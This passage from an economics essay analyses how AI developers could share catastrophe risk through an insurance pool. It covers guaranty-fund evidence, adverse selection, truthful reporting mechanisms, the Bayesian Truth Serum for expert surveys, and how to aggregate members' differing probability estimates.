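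The researchers examined 135 property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. More than 35% had increased their total premiums by over 50%, after inflation, in the two years before the year of failure. Among 540 solvent insurers of similar size, the proportion was less than half as high. The fast-growing insurers that failed had also moved into business where claims take a long time to arrive, which rose from 31% to 70% of their premiums over the two years. That share barely changed at the slower-growing insurers that failed.

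Moral hazard would produce this pattern, but Bohn and Hall acknowledge that the pattern doesn't prove the funds caused it. A nearly bankrupt insurer has reason to gamble even without a fund, since its owners can't lose more than they have invested. Rapid growth can also cause a failure by itself if a company misjudges its new business.

Better evidence on monitoring comes from comparing states that differ in who finally pays for an insurer's failure. Some states let insurers deduct assessments from their taxes, which passes part of the cost to taxpayers. *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1996) found that life insurers had lower overall stock market risk in states where taxpayers did not pay. These insurers held more risky assets but also more capital to absorb losses. One explanation is that insurers watch one another more closely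 when a failure will cost them money, which would support the case for peer monitoring. However, the states may also differ in other ways that affect insurers' risk.

Firms that expect to be charged for shared losses can also protect themselves by doing less business. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, studied 48 failures of home insurers between 2000 and 2016. For each surviving insurer, they compared business in states where the failed company had operated to business in other states. Survivors' premiums in the affected states fell by 6.5% a year relative to the other states after signs of distress, and by 10.5% a year after the formal insolvency.

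Abramson and colleagues found that surviving insurers retreated similarly after failures caused by accounting errors or bad management. This suggests that the retreat is not only caution after natural disasters, which cause some failures. Premiums fell more than twice as much in states that did not let insurers deduct assessments from their taxes. There was no significant retreat in New York, where insurers pay into the fund in advance, but one state is little evidence for a general conclusion.

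A large bill for a peer's failure may lead firms to monitor the peer, but it can also make them leave. Guaranty funds based each surviving insurer's assessment on its market share shortly before the insolvency, so insurers could pay less by doing less business. An AI pool could avoid this by collecting money in advance or by fixing each member's share of any later charge before anyone knows which developer is in trouble.

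### Whether insurers make firms safer

Scholars disagree about whether insurance reduces harm after accounting for moral hazard. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness their cover encourages. He expects this mainly where firms already had too little reason to be careful. C fits this description because it refuses the testing when uninsured but accepts it when it is insured and its payments track its risk.

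Trout argues that leading AI developers have several problems besides being judgment-proof. They are racing for market share, and their competitors benefit from much of the safety research they pay for. An insurer that covers the whole industry benefits more from that research, just as an insurer of a whole neighbourhood gains more from a fireproof house than one homeowner does. He also thinks young companies tend to neglect the risk of rare disasters.

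The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes, are more pessimistic. They think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that lead firms to reduce their risks. Their doubts draw on cyber insurance, and Schwarcz had earlier worked with Kenneth Abraham on the limits of regulation by insurance in general. The sceptics' evidence, as Trout summarises it, includes cases of insurers underpricing risks to win customers and helping customers avoid liability instead of harm. After some cyberattacks, for instance, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. Withholding them made another attack more likely.

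Trout accepts that this happens and recommends disclosure laws and strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, to reduce the benefit of hiding evidence. In the worked case, however, C buys the testing of its own accord under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, so strict liability helps with C only if the insurer can reward C for testing.

Trout cites American workers' compensation as evidence that insurers can improve safety. It made employers clearly liable for injuries, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but machinery and working practices also improved over those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. His example on pricing is stronger. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right,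 while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. But a good estimate for a whole industry doesn't show that insurers can tell careful operators from careless ones.

Trout replies that even crude pricing helps, because premiums based on a company's size or the scale of its deployments still discourage excessive activity. This is true, and such premiums would be relevant to C's decision to release a harmful model. But they would not persuade C to buy the testing, since C's premium would be the same with or without it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, though he says the company did not fund the research.

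Keeping AI developers careful depends largely on whether insurers can measure care before a disaster. Trout and colleagues propose setting premiums using scores from performance evaluations, along with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This is much cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction and doesn't require decades of claims data. However, they also estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a score could be out of date well before an annual policy ends. An insurer would have to keep testing, and would need the developer's cooperation to test unreleased models.

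## Truthful reporting: when members know their own risk best

A pool that can't test its members' models has to rely on what the members tell it. Suppose the pool knows that its three developers have accident rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, but not which developer has which rate, while each developer knows only its own. All three will claim 1%, so the pool charges each the average expected loss, $0.24bn a year.

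That is twice A's expected loss. If A leaves, the average for B and C rises to $0.30bn, which is more than B's expected loss of $0.24bn. If B leaves too, C is alone with a premium of $0.36bn. Safer parties tend to leave a pool whose price doesn't reflect their lower risk, which economists call adverse selection.

Risk aversion slows the process. With the $8bn risk tolerance assumed earlier, A would pay up to $0.27bn a year for full cover, so a premium of $0.24bn wouldn't drive it out. At that premium, A would leave if its tolerance were above about $9.4bn. But a mutual offers less than full cover, because its members still face uncertain bills. After adjusting for risk, the equal split costs A $0.31bn a year, more than the $0.27bn it would pay for full cover, so A leaves. B then stays, because splitting losses with C costs it $0.67bn, compared with $1.29bn alone. The pool loses only A, but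 A is the member best able to absorb losses.

Compulsory membership would keep A in the pool, but A would then subsidise the other two by $0.12bn a year, and no developer could lower its premium by becoming safer.

### Sorting by retention

A pool can also offer a choice of contracts, so that members reveal their risk by what they choose. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied customers who are identical except for their chance of an accident, which they know and insurers don't. In their model, insurers compete, care only about expected profit, and can enter the market freely, and each customer buys one contract.

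In this market, no single contract for everyone can last. A rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price. Safe customers would switch, because they give up little by having less cover. Risky customers would stay, and the original insurer would lose money on them.

The only possible equilibrium therefore has two contracts. Suppose a developer with a risk tolerance of $4bn has an accident rate of either 1% or 3%:

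| Risk-adjusted cost, $bn a year | Full cover, premium $0.36bn | Retention of $5.02bn, premium $0.07bn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a 1% accident rate | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Developer with a 3% accident rate | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The safer developer takes the retention. The riskier one is indifferent between the two policies, and a slightly higher retention would make it choose full cover. This separation costs the safer developer about $0.05bn a year, because it would get full cover for $0.12bn if insurers could see its accident rate. The riskier developer gains nothing from that loss. As Rothschild and Stiglitz point out, everyone could be better off if risky customers admitted that they were risky.

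Even this equilibrium wouldn't exist if fewer than about 22% of developers had the 3% rate, because a rival could then attract both types with one contract and still make a profit. That contract couldn't last either, for the reason above. Competition between insurers causes this problem, so a pool without rivals could keep offering both contracts.

Other assumptions matter more for AI. A risky developer could choose the cheap contract and insure its retention elsewhere, unless the pool could forbid this. A retention also deters only a firm that would pay it. A developer with a 3% accident rate but only $3bn of assets would prefer the cheap contract, which would cost it about $0.20bn a year. Rothschild and Stiglitz also restrict their model to risks that insurers can diversify, which excludes nuclear war, floods and plagues. A flaw shared by every developer's models would probably be excluded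 too.

*Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (Andraos and Ghossoub, 2026) examines when premiums can make a given set of retentions truthful, meaning that each type of customer chooses the contract designed for it. Suppose two risk-neutral developers have annual accident rates of 1% and 3%. A $5bn retention costs the safer one an expected $0.05bn a year and the riskier one $0.15bn. If the pool wants only the safer developer to take the retention, any premium discount between those amounts will work. No premium can make only the riskier developer take it, because the discount would have to be at least $0.15bn, which would also attract the safer developer.

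Their general condition is that, for every cycle of risk types θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ, with θₙ₊₁ = θ₀,

Σ [u(θₖ₊₁, θₖ) − u(θₖ, θₖ)] ≤ 0

Here u(θ, θ̂) is the value that type θ places on the contract designed for type θ̂, before paying the premium. The condition means that passing the contracts around a circle of types must never raise their total value. Premiums don't appear because each one would be added once and subtracted once.

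For ordinary deductibles, where the customer pays losses up to a fixed amount, the condition is that the deductible must not rise with risk. This assumes that riskier customers are also more risk averse, as C is compared with A. When accident rates can take any value in a range, the retentions also determine the differences between premiums, so the pool can only raise or lower all premiums by the same amount.

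Sorting therefore gives the riskiest developer the most cover, but the previous section argued for retentions because they make developers careful. If C's accident rate depends on its own decisions, the pool still has to inspect C.

Members might also misreport losses that have already happened. *Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) uses a "no-sabotage" condition, under which no member's final burden falls when the pool's total loss rises. Conditional mean sharing can violate this condition. In the earlier example, where an accident costs $12.1bn at A and $12.2bn at B, A could let its damage grow by $0.1bn, and B would then pay the whole bill. Under the no-sabotage condition, a member gains nothing by hiding a loss or making a real one worse, though the pool must still check for invented losses.

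### What truthful mechanisms can't do

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns members' reports into a decision and payments. It is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no member gains by lying. The strict version requires honesty to be best whatever the others report, while the weaker, Bayesian version requires it to be best only on average, provided that the others are honest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that a truthful mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any other procedure, including haggling. Because of this result, called the revelation principle, limits on what truthful mechanisms can achieve also apply to those procedures.

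Suppose C wants A to take over part of C's risk. The deal would benefit C by v and cost A w. C knows only v, and A knows only w. The two amounts are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1bn. An efficient mechanism makes the deal whenever v is greater than w.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to do this in the early 1970s. In this deal, C pays the cost that A reports, and A receives the benefit that C reports. Each firm's report affects whether the deal happens but not the price that firm pays or receives, so both do best by being honest. But if v is $0.8bn and w is $0.3bn, C pays $0.3bn and A receives $0.8bn, so someone else must provide the other $0.5bn. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that such mechanisms don't in general balance their budgets. B could cover the gap without distorting anyone's incentives, but it would have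 no reason to.

Some mechanisms produce a surplus instead, and returning it to the members can give them a reason to lie. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) proposes a way around this. In one example, an auction's winner owes $6 and two losers owe nothing. Before anyone bids, the organiser publishes two payment rules, and an outside event decides which one applies. One rule splits the $6 between the losers, and the other returns it to the winner. Bidders who consider only their own worst case behave as if there were no refund, so they still bid honestly. The method works only if members are unusually pessimistic, and it can't repair a deficit like the one in A and C's deal.

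D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, balance the budget by using the weaker standard of truthfulness. In their mechanism, often called the expected-externality mechanism, each member's payment reflects the average effect of its report on the others. If C reports v, the deal happens whenever A's cost is below v, which costs A v²/2 on average. If A reports w, the deal brings C an average benefit of (1 − w²)/2. In billions of dollars, C therefore pays A

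v²/2 + (1 − w²)/2 − k

where k is a fixed amount that the parties set in advance. The payment is due whether or not the deal happens, and a negative amount means that A pays C. Both firms do best on average by being honest, the deal happens exactly when it should, and no money enters or leaves.

But one of the firms may refuse to take part. If k is $0.33bn, C never expects to lose, but A expects to lose whenever its cost is above $0.42bn. A smaller k would help A but drive C away when C's benefit is low. To attract both firms whatever A's cost and C's benefit, somebody would have to add about $0.17bn, which is the entire average gain from the deal.

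Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other mechanism can avoid this problem. When one buyer and one seller have independent private values whose ranges overlap, no truthful mechanism can always produce the efficient trade with voluntary participation and no subsidy. The loss need not be large. Suppose A and C each name a price and, if C's is higher, trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, they trade only when C's benefit exceeds A's cost by at least $0.25bn. This captures about 84% of the possible gain, and no voluntary mechanism without a subsidy can do better on average.

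### Which assumptions fit a pool

All three results assume members value an extra dollar the same however much money they have. This resembles the cash additivity discussed earlier and fits C poorly for the same reason. Green and Laffont's result also requires honest reporting to be each member's best choice whatever the others report. A pool could accept the weaker standard, though it would still have no outsider to cover a deficit.

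The expected-externality mechanism requires members to agree on how likely each possible report is. In its simplest form, it also requires their private information to be independent. *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, gives a more general condition on beliefs, but AI developers have little shared history from which to form such beliefs.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't prove that an AI pool must be inefficient, because a pool differs from the theorem's setting in two ways. The theorem concerns a single object that can't be divided, whereas a pool can divide a risk in any proportion. The theorem also assumes that each party's cost is private, but A's cost in a real deal would depend partly on C's accident rate, which C knows better than A does. The theorem's other conditions, voluntary entry and no subsidy, still apply to a pool, and the Academy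 reports that voluntary participation conflicts with full efficiency in a large class of models.

With a suitable k, A and C can each expect to gain about $0.08bn from the expected-externality mechanism if they join before learning their own numbers. Developers might therefore accept a rule for the next generation of models that they would refuse once they knew how risky their own models were. This works only if they can't leave after finding out.

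Requiring unanimity can also block shared projects. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that, when members have private information and everyone must consent, the chance of funding a shared project can fall to zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may partly explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimous agreement. A pool that wants to fund joint safety research therefore has reason to let a majority decide.

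### When members judge one another

Members may know more about their rivals than an outside insurer does, so the pool could ask them to assess one another. But their shares have to add up to the whole bill, so a member can reduce its own share by exaggerating its rivals' risk. Suppose the pool averages the three developers' estimates of each developer's risk and divides losses in proportion to those averages. If everyone is honest, A pays $2bn of a $12bn loss. If A doubles its estimates for B and C, its bill falls to $1.57bn. If all three double their estimates for their rivals, the shares are the same as under honest reporting, but the pool's estimate of each developer's risk is two-thirds too high.

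Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, describe the same temptation when a team divides a reward according to its members' ratings of one another. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, try to remove it by letting no member's report affect its own share. Each member reports only how the others compare. With three members, A's share is

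1 / (1 + B's risk relative to A's, according to C + C's risk relative to A's, according to B)

and the formulas for B and C have the same form. If all three report honestly, they pay one-sixth, one-third and one-half. But if B says that C is six times as risky as A, when the true figure is three, the shares add up to only 99%, leaving $0.12bn of a $12bn loss unpaid.

De Clippel and colleagues prove that with three members, only one rule ignores each member's own report when setting that member's share and also follows the reports whenever they all agree. That rule collects too little whenever the reports conflict. With four or more members, some rules always collect the full amount. One such rule splits the bill into equal parts, one per member. For each part, a different member has no say and pays whatever the formula leaves over. Adding a fourth developer to a three-member pool could therefore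 make honest peer assessment easier.

*Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem* (2016) tested four mechanisms in a large experiment with groups of three. Two did well on both efficiency and perceived fairness. In both, people reported what their partners deserved, and neither mechanism encouraged them to exaggerate what they themselves deserved.

But developers care about more than their own shares. C might overstate A's risk because a larger bill would weaken a competitor. Under the three-member formula, A and B could also collude by both exaggerating C's risk, since each one's exaggeration lowers the other's share.

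### Trout's survey of experts and developers

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes asking a much larger group. Under its plan, the US government would indemnify AI developers against disasters too large for private insurance and charge a fee on each large training run. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold of effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms), so safe developers couldn't leave. The fee would depend on risk. Trout contrasts this with the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so didn't reward operators for running it carefully.

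A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. Independent experts and the developers would estimate how likely each kind is in a regular survey, perhaps every year. Trout thinks this would cost less than inspections and would let developers reveal what their private information implies about risk without exposing the information itself.

To reward honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and predict how many others will choose each one. They earn more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. The method assumes that people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes an answer therefore expects it to be more common than the rest of the group does, and so expects to earn the most by answering honestly.

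For a respondent who chooses answer k, the two parts of the score are:

information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

prediction score = Σ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ), summed over all answers j

Here x̄ is the actual share of respondents choosing an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share, and y is the respondent's own prediction. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

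Suppose a survey asks whether C's yearly chance of an accident is above 2%. All the experts begin by thinking that there is a 50% chance that it is. They also know that 60% of experts will see a warning sign if it is, and 20% if it isn't. An expert who sees the sign becomes 75% confident in "yes" and predicts that half the group will agree. An expert who doesn't see it answers "no" and predicts that a third will say "yes". If C really is that risky, the scores are:

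| Answer | Share giving it | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| No | 40% | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.49 |

The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" was only 43%, so "yes" was surprisingly common. Before the results arrive, an expert who has seen the sign expects an information score of 0.11 for answering "yes" and −0.19 for answering "no". Lying would therefore lower the expert's expected score by about 0.30 points. Respondents' total scores add up to zero, so those who answered "no" pay those who answered "yes" unless the government adds money.

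*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) sets out the four assumptions under which Prelec's theorem states that honesty is an equilibrium. Respondents start with the same beliefs, it doesn't matter who receives which evidence, each respondent's evidence is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed, and the group is large. The organiser doesn't need to know the respondents' starting beliefs, whereas a related technique, peer prediction, requires the organiser to know both those beliefs and how respondents update them, as Lehmann (2024) explains in a review of such methods.

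Three developers couldn't use the method by themselves. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), the method strictly guarantees honesty only with an infinite number of respondents. Trout's survey comes closer to that condition by including many outside experts.

### Conflicts of interest and collusion

A developer that pays the fee has a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests making the survey rewards large enough to outweigh this incentive. Suppose C's fee rises steadily from $0.12bn if nobody answers "yes" to $0.36bn if everybody does. With 100 respondents, C's own answer changes its fee by $2.4m, so the survey would have to pay about $7.9m a point for C to answer honestly. At that rate, an academic who honestly answered "no" in the example would owe about $3.8m. Few would take part unless the government also paid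 everyone a large fixed sum.

Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee. This costs less and removes the direct conflict of interest. Developers could still agree to understate the risk together, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. For the same reason, each would gain by exaggerating the risk, so the survey payments would still have to be large enough to outweigh that gain.

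The Bayesian Truth Serum gives some protection against collusion, because the average information score is highest when everyone is honest. But that protection fails if the colluders care mainly about the fee. Suppose ten of the 100 respondents agree to answer "no" while predicting that 99% will say "yes". Their predictions lower the group's expected share of "no" answers, so "no" is more common than predicted and gets a higher information score than "yes" (0.20 against 0.15). The ten lose heavily on their predictions, so a developer would have to compensate them. Trout recommends heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of respondents without a stake in the result.

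### Shared errors and disasters without a track record

The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. If every expert relied on the same faulty safety test, they might all honestly put C's accident rate at 1%. They would agree, predict that agreement and receive no penalty. The programme would then charge C $0.12bn a year for a risk worth $0.36bn. Adding more experts who trusted the same test wouldn't help. Combining honest estimates that differ is a separate problem, which the programme would face even without a shared error.

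Public information also weakens the incentive to answer honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that, in Prelec's analysis, the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. If everyone knew that 60% would answer "yes", both answers would have an information score of zero. Trout would therefore forbid participants to poll the experts shortly before the survey. But a yearly survey creates the same problem even without such a poll, since last year's fees would reveal roughly how people had answered.

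The method can pay respondents immediately, without waiting to learn who was right, which is an advantage for disasters that may never happen or happen only once. But it is hard to tell whether its estimates are accurate. Trout considers the existing experiments consistent with the theory but wants more of them, and Lehmann suggests that simpler methods may be easier to test and use. The programme could at least include questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how many serious incidents developers will report. Accurate answers would be some evidence of skill, although an expert who predicts ordinary incidents well may still be wrong about a catastrophe.

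## Disagreement: agreeing on probabilities and on rules

Members who report their estimates honestly may still disagree. Suppose member A puts the chance that a certain law will pass this year at 20%, and member B puts it at 80%. The law would cost the pool nothing. They propose a clause under which A pays B $1bn if the law passes and B pays A $1bn if it doesn't. Each expects to gain $0.6bn (80% of $1bn minus 20% of $1bn). But one member's gain is the other's loss, so they couldn't both expect to gain if they agreed on the probability.

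Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning that everyone prefers the same option but for reasons that contradict each other. The clause creates risk rather than sharing it. With the risk tolerances assumed earlier ($8bn for A and $4bn for B), A values the clause at $0.56bn and B at $0.51bn. If both had put the chance at 50%, the clause would have left them worse off by a combined $0.19bn.

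When members disagree about probabilities, the condition for Pareto optimality in Borch's theorem weights each member's marginal utility in a state by that member's own probability for the state. For A and B, the efficient bet is then about $3.7bn each way. A pool that required its rules to be Pareto optimal in this sense would have to include that bet in them.

A bet can also look like an ordinary division of losses. If A thinks accidents with coding agents are rare and B thinks the same of accidents with medical models, each will gladly take a larger share of the losses it considers unlikely. Ogaku rules out pure side bets by considering only divisions in which nobody profits from a loss and nobody pays in a year without one. That would exclude the clause about the law, but A and B could still bet on which kind of accident will happen.

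### Mongin's argument

Economists usually treat a change that everyone prefers as an improvement. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he wrote in 1997, asks what would justify an outside observer, such as a regulator, in agreeing. He starts from three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
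3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from the members' own reasons. A wants the clause because A thinks the law will probably fail, and B wants it because B thinks the law will probably pass. These reasons contradict each other, and the third premise gives the observer no way to choose between them, so the observer has no obligation either to endorse the clause or to oppose it.

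Mongin's example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no real change. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge.

The disagreement can be small. Suppose A puts C's chance of an accident at 2% and B puts it at 3%. They could make an even-money bet on whether either C has an accident or a roulette wheel lands on red, which it does 48.7% of the time, or both. A thinks the chance of this is just under 50% and B thinks it is just over, so each expects to gain about $5m from a $1bn bet. A risk-averse firm would want a smaller stake, but both would still accept some stake. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice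 under uncertainty, any difference in probabilities produces infinitely many such cases if the parties also rank two outcomes in opposite ways.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because consent seems to matter in itself. Mongin partly allows for this by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that a decision is legitimate because it comes from the people it binds. On that view, A and B may be entitled to sign the clause even though their agreement doesn't show that it is an improvement.

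### The no-betting criterion

Banning every contract between parties who disagree about probabilities would ban most insurance. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a narrower test. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is at least one probability distribution under which they would all prefer it, even if none of them believes that distribution.

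One example is a computer scientist who wants $1m for a start-up that would make $10m if it succeeded. She puts the chance of success at 90%, and her investor puts it at 30%. The deal passes the test because both would gain if the chance were 90%. The clause between A and B fails the same test.

The regulator can test a clause without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and his co-authors prove that a single belief can justify a deal to every party exactly when, however one weights the parties, their weighted utility rises in at least one state of the world. If A and B are risk neutral and have equal weights, the clause leaves their weighted total unchanged whether the law passes or fails, so the regulator can reject it. Gilboa and his co-authors imagine regulators requiring the parties to a large financial deal to present one belief under which nobody loses, using utility functions from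 an approved range. A pool could require the same for any special clause.

The test is lenient enough to pass an insurance deal that leaves one party worse off by another's estimate. Suppose A offers to take $6bn of C's possible $12bn loss for $0.5bn a year. A thinks C has a 4% chance of an accident, while C thinks it is 8%. Both would gain if the chance were 4%, so the deal passes. But if it were 8%, A would need at least $0.68bn a year, so A would lose. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, under which every party must gain according to every party's belief. That test rejects the deal, which seems right if C's estimate is higher because C knows its own models better.

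The lenient test also has a loophole, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. A and B could add an outcome that both consider impossible, in which a benefactor pays each of them $5bn. The clause would then pass the lenient test, because both firms would gain if they thought that outcome likely. The stricter test closes this loophole, since neither firm believes the payment could happen.

Parties who agree on a range of probabilities instead of a single figure can still reach a spurious agreement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians do so while sharing the range from 20% to 80%. But Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that requiring one shared probability may be too narrow when people can't settle on precise probabilities. Developers insuring against an unprecedented disaster could well be in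 that position.

### Overriding the members' judgement

The main objection to such tests is that they override the judgement of willing parties. Duffie (2014) asks in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs* why society should stop two investors who know that they disagree, want to bet anyway and harm nobody else. He also doubts that beliefs should be treated differently from tastes. Gilboa and his co-authors reply that two people can prefer different fruit without either being mistaken, but A and B can't both be right about the law.

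Duffie adds that a regulator can't reliably tell whether a party trades because of its beliefs or its needs. B would make the same choices if it accepted A's estimate of 20% but valued an extra dollar 16 times as highly if the law passed as if it didn't. B could therefore present its bet as insurance against the law, and that description might be true.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, turn the objection into a theorem. They propose that a consistent regulator should meet three conditions:

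1. It permits any trade that all the parties want if they share the same beliefs.
2. If it permits several such trades separately, it permits them together.
3. If it permits two unrelated trades together, it permits each one alone.

The only policy that meets all three conditions is to permit everything. Suppose two more developers, D and E, join the pool. D shares A's estimate and would suffer if the law passed, while E shares B's estimate and would suffer if it failed. A insures D, and B insures E. The regulator permits both trades under the first condition and their combination under the second. But the combined payments are the same as if D and E insured each other and A and B made their bet. By the third condition, the regulator must then permit the bet on its own.

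The no-betting criterion avoids the problem by dropping the second condition. A regulator could instead distinguish the two cases by looking at who contracted with whom. This would be difficult in a pool that settles everything through one account, where only each member's net payment is visible.

Duffie accepts that harm to third parties is relevant to policy but sets it aside, which limits how far his argument applies to an AI pool. If C lost a $1bn bet in the year of its accident, it would have $6bn left for its victims instead of $7bn. That alone is a good reason to keep large bets out of the pool, without settling whether beliefs differ from tastes.

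### Whether the pool can have beliefs of its own

Members can agree on insurance without agreeing on the odds, but the pool must make some decisions as a whole. To set C's premium or decide how much reinsurance to buy, it needs one estimate of the risk and one way of valuing the results.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) shows that three conditions that look mild can be met together only if one member dictates the group's beliefs. The first is that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The second is that if all members hold the same belief, the group adopts it. The third is that the group's decisions are Pareto optimal.

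The clause about the law shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose A and B are risk neutral, and the pool averages their estimates to 50% and gives A's gains 60% of the weight and B's 40%. Suppose also that the clause is changed so that A pays B if the law passes or if a wheel with a 20% chance of landing on red does so.

| | A | B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A pays B | 36% | 84% | 60% |
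| Expected gain from the clause, $bn | 0.28 | 0.68 | −0.04 |

Both members want the clause, but the pool rejects it. By adjusting the wheel, A and B can produce such a conflict whenever the pool's estimate lies between theirs or equals B's. To avoid it, the pool would have to adopt A's estimate exactly, or B's if B had more weight. With equal weights, the pool would be indifferent to every such clause even though both members wanted it. More flexible models of group preference may not help, since *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a more general class of preferences.

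Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reply that the group shouldn't have to respect every unanimous preference. They describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, so each must be more than five-sixths sure he will win. Society has no reason to rank the duel above peace just because both men prefer it.

Their alternative applies only when the members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights on the probabilities must add up to one, but without a further condition some could be negative, or one member could have all the weight. Because A and B disagree about the odds, the condition doesn't apply to the clause,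 so the pool may average their estimates to 50% and reject it.

This seems an acceptable drawback for a pool. The unanimous preferences it ignores include many preferences for bets, although it could sometimes ignore a useful trade between members who disagree.

### Two ways to average

The weighted sum in that result is a linear average. Its main rival is the geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities, takes a root, and rescales so that the chances of an accident and no accident add up to one. For two members with equal weight it is

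p = √(p_A p_B) / [√(p_A p_B) + √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B))]

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines estimates of 30% and 80% into 55% with the linear average and 57% with the geometric average. The difference matters more for rare events. If A puts C's chance of an accident at 1% and B puts it at 9%, the linear average is 5% and the geometric average is 3.1%. An actuarially fair premium for C would be $0.60bn a year using the linear average and $0.37bn using the geometric average.

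The two averages also respond differently to news. Suppose everyone then sees a warning that is ten times as likely in a year with an accident as in a year without one:

| Chance of an accident at C | A | B | Linear average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 1% | 9% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Members update, then the pool averages | 9.2% | 49.7% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| The pool averages, then updates | – | – | 34.5% | 24.0% |

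With the linear average, C's premium depends on whether the pool averages probabilities before or after the news, so members could argue about the timing. The geometric average gives the same answer either way, a property called external Bayesianity. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group that maximises expected utility and updates consistently must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically, given minimal conditions on continuity and respect for unanimity.

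However, the geometric average has a serious weakness in a pool, because one overconfident member can bring the pool's probability of a catastrophe close to zero. If A reports 0.001% instead of 1%, the geometric average falls to about 0.1% and C's premium falls to $12m, while the linear average would still be 4.5%. If any member reports zero, the geometric average is also zero.

Linear averaging is also easier to defend as a fair procedure. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that, with more than two possible outcomes, it is the only method that both preserves unanimous opinions and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second property prevents anyone from changing the answer to one question by adding another to the agenda. The drawback is that each member's weight must be the same on every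 question, so the pool couldn't trust A more about cyberattacks and B more about medical accidents.

Both averages can be badly wrong when members have different evidence. If A and B both started at 3% and independent evidence moved each to 6%, the correct combined estimate would be 11.6%, because there are two pieces of evidence against C. Either average would give 6%.

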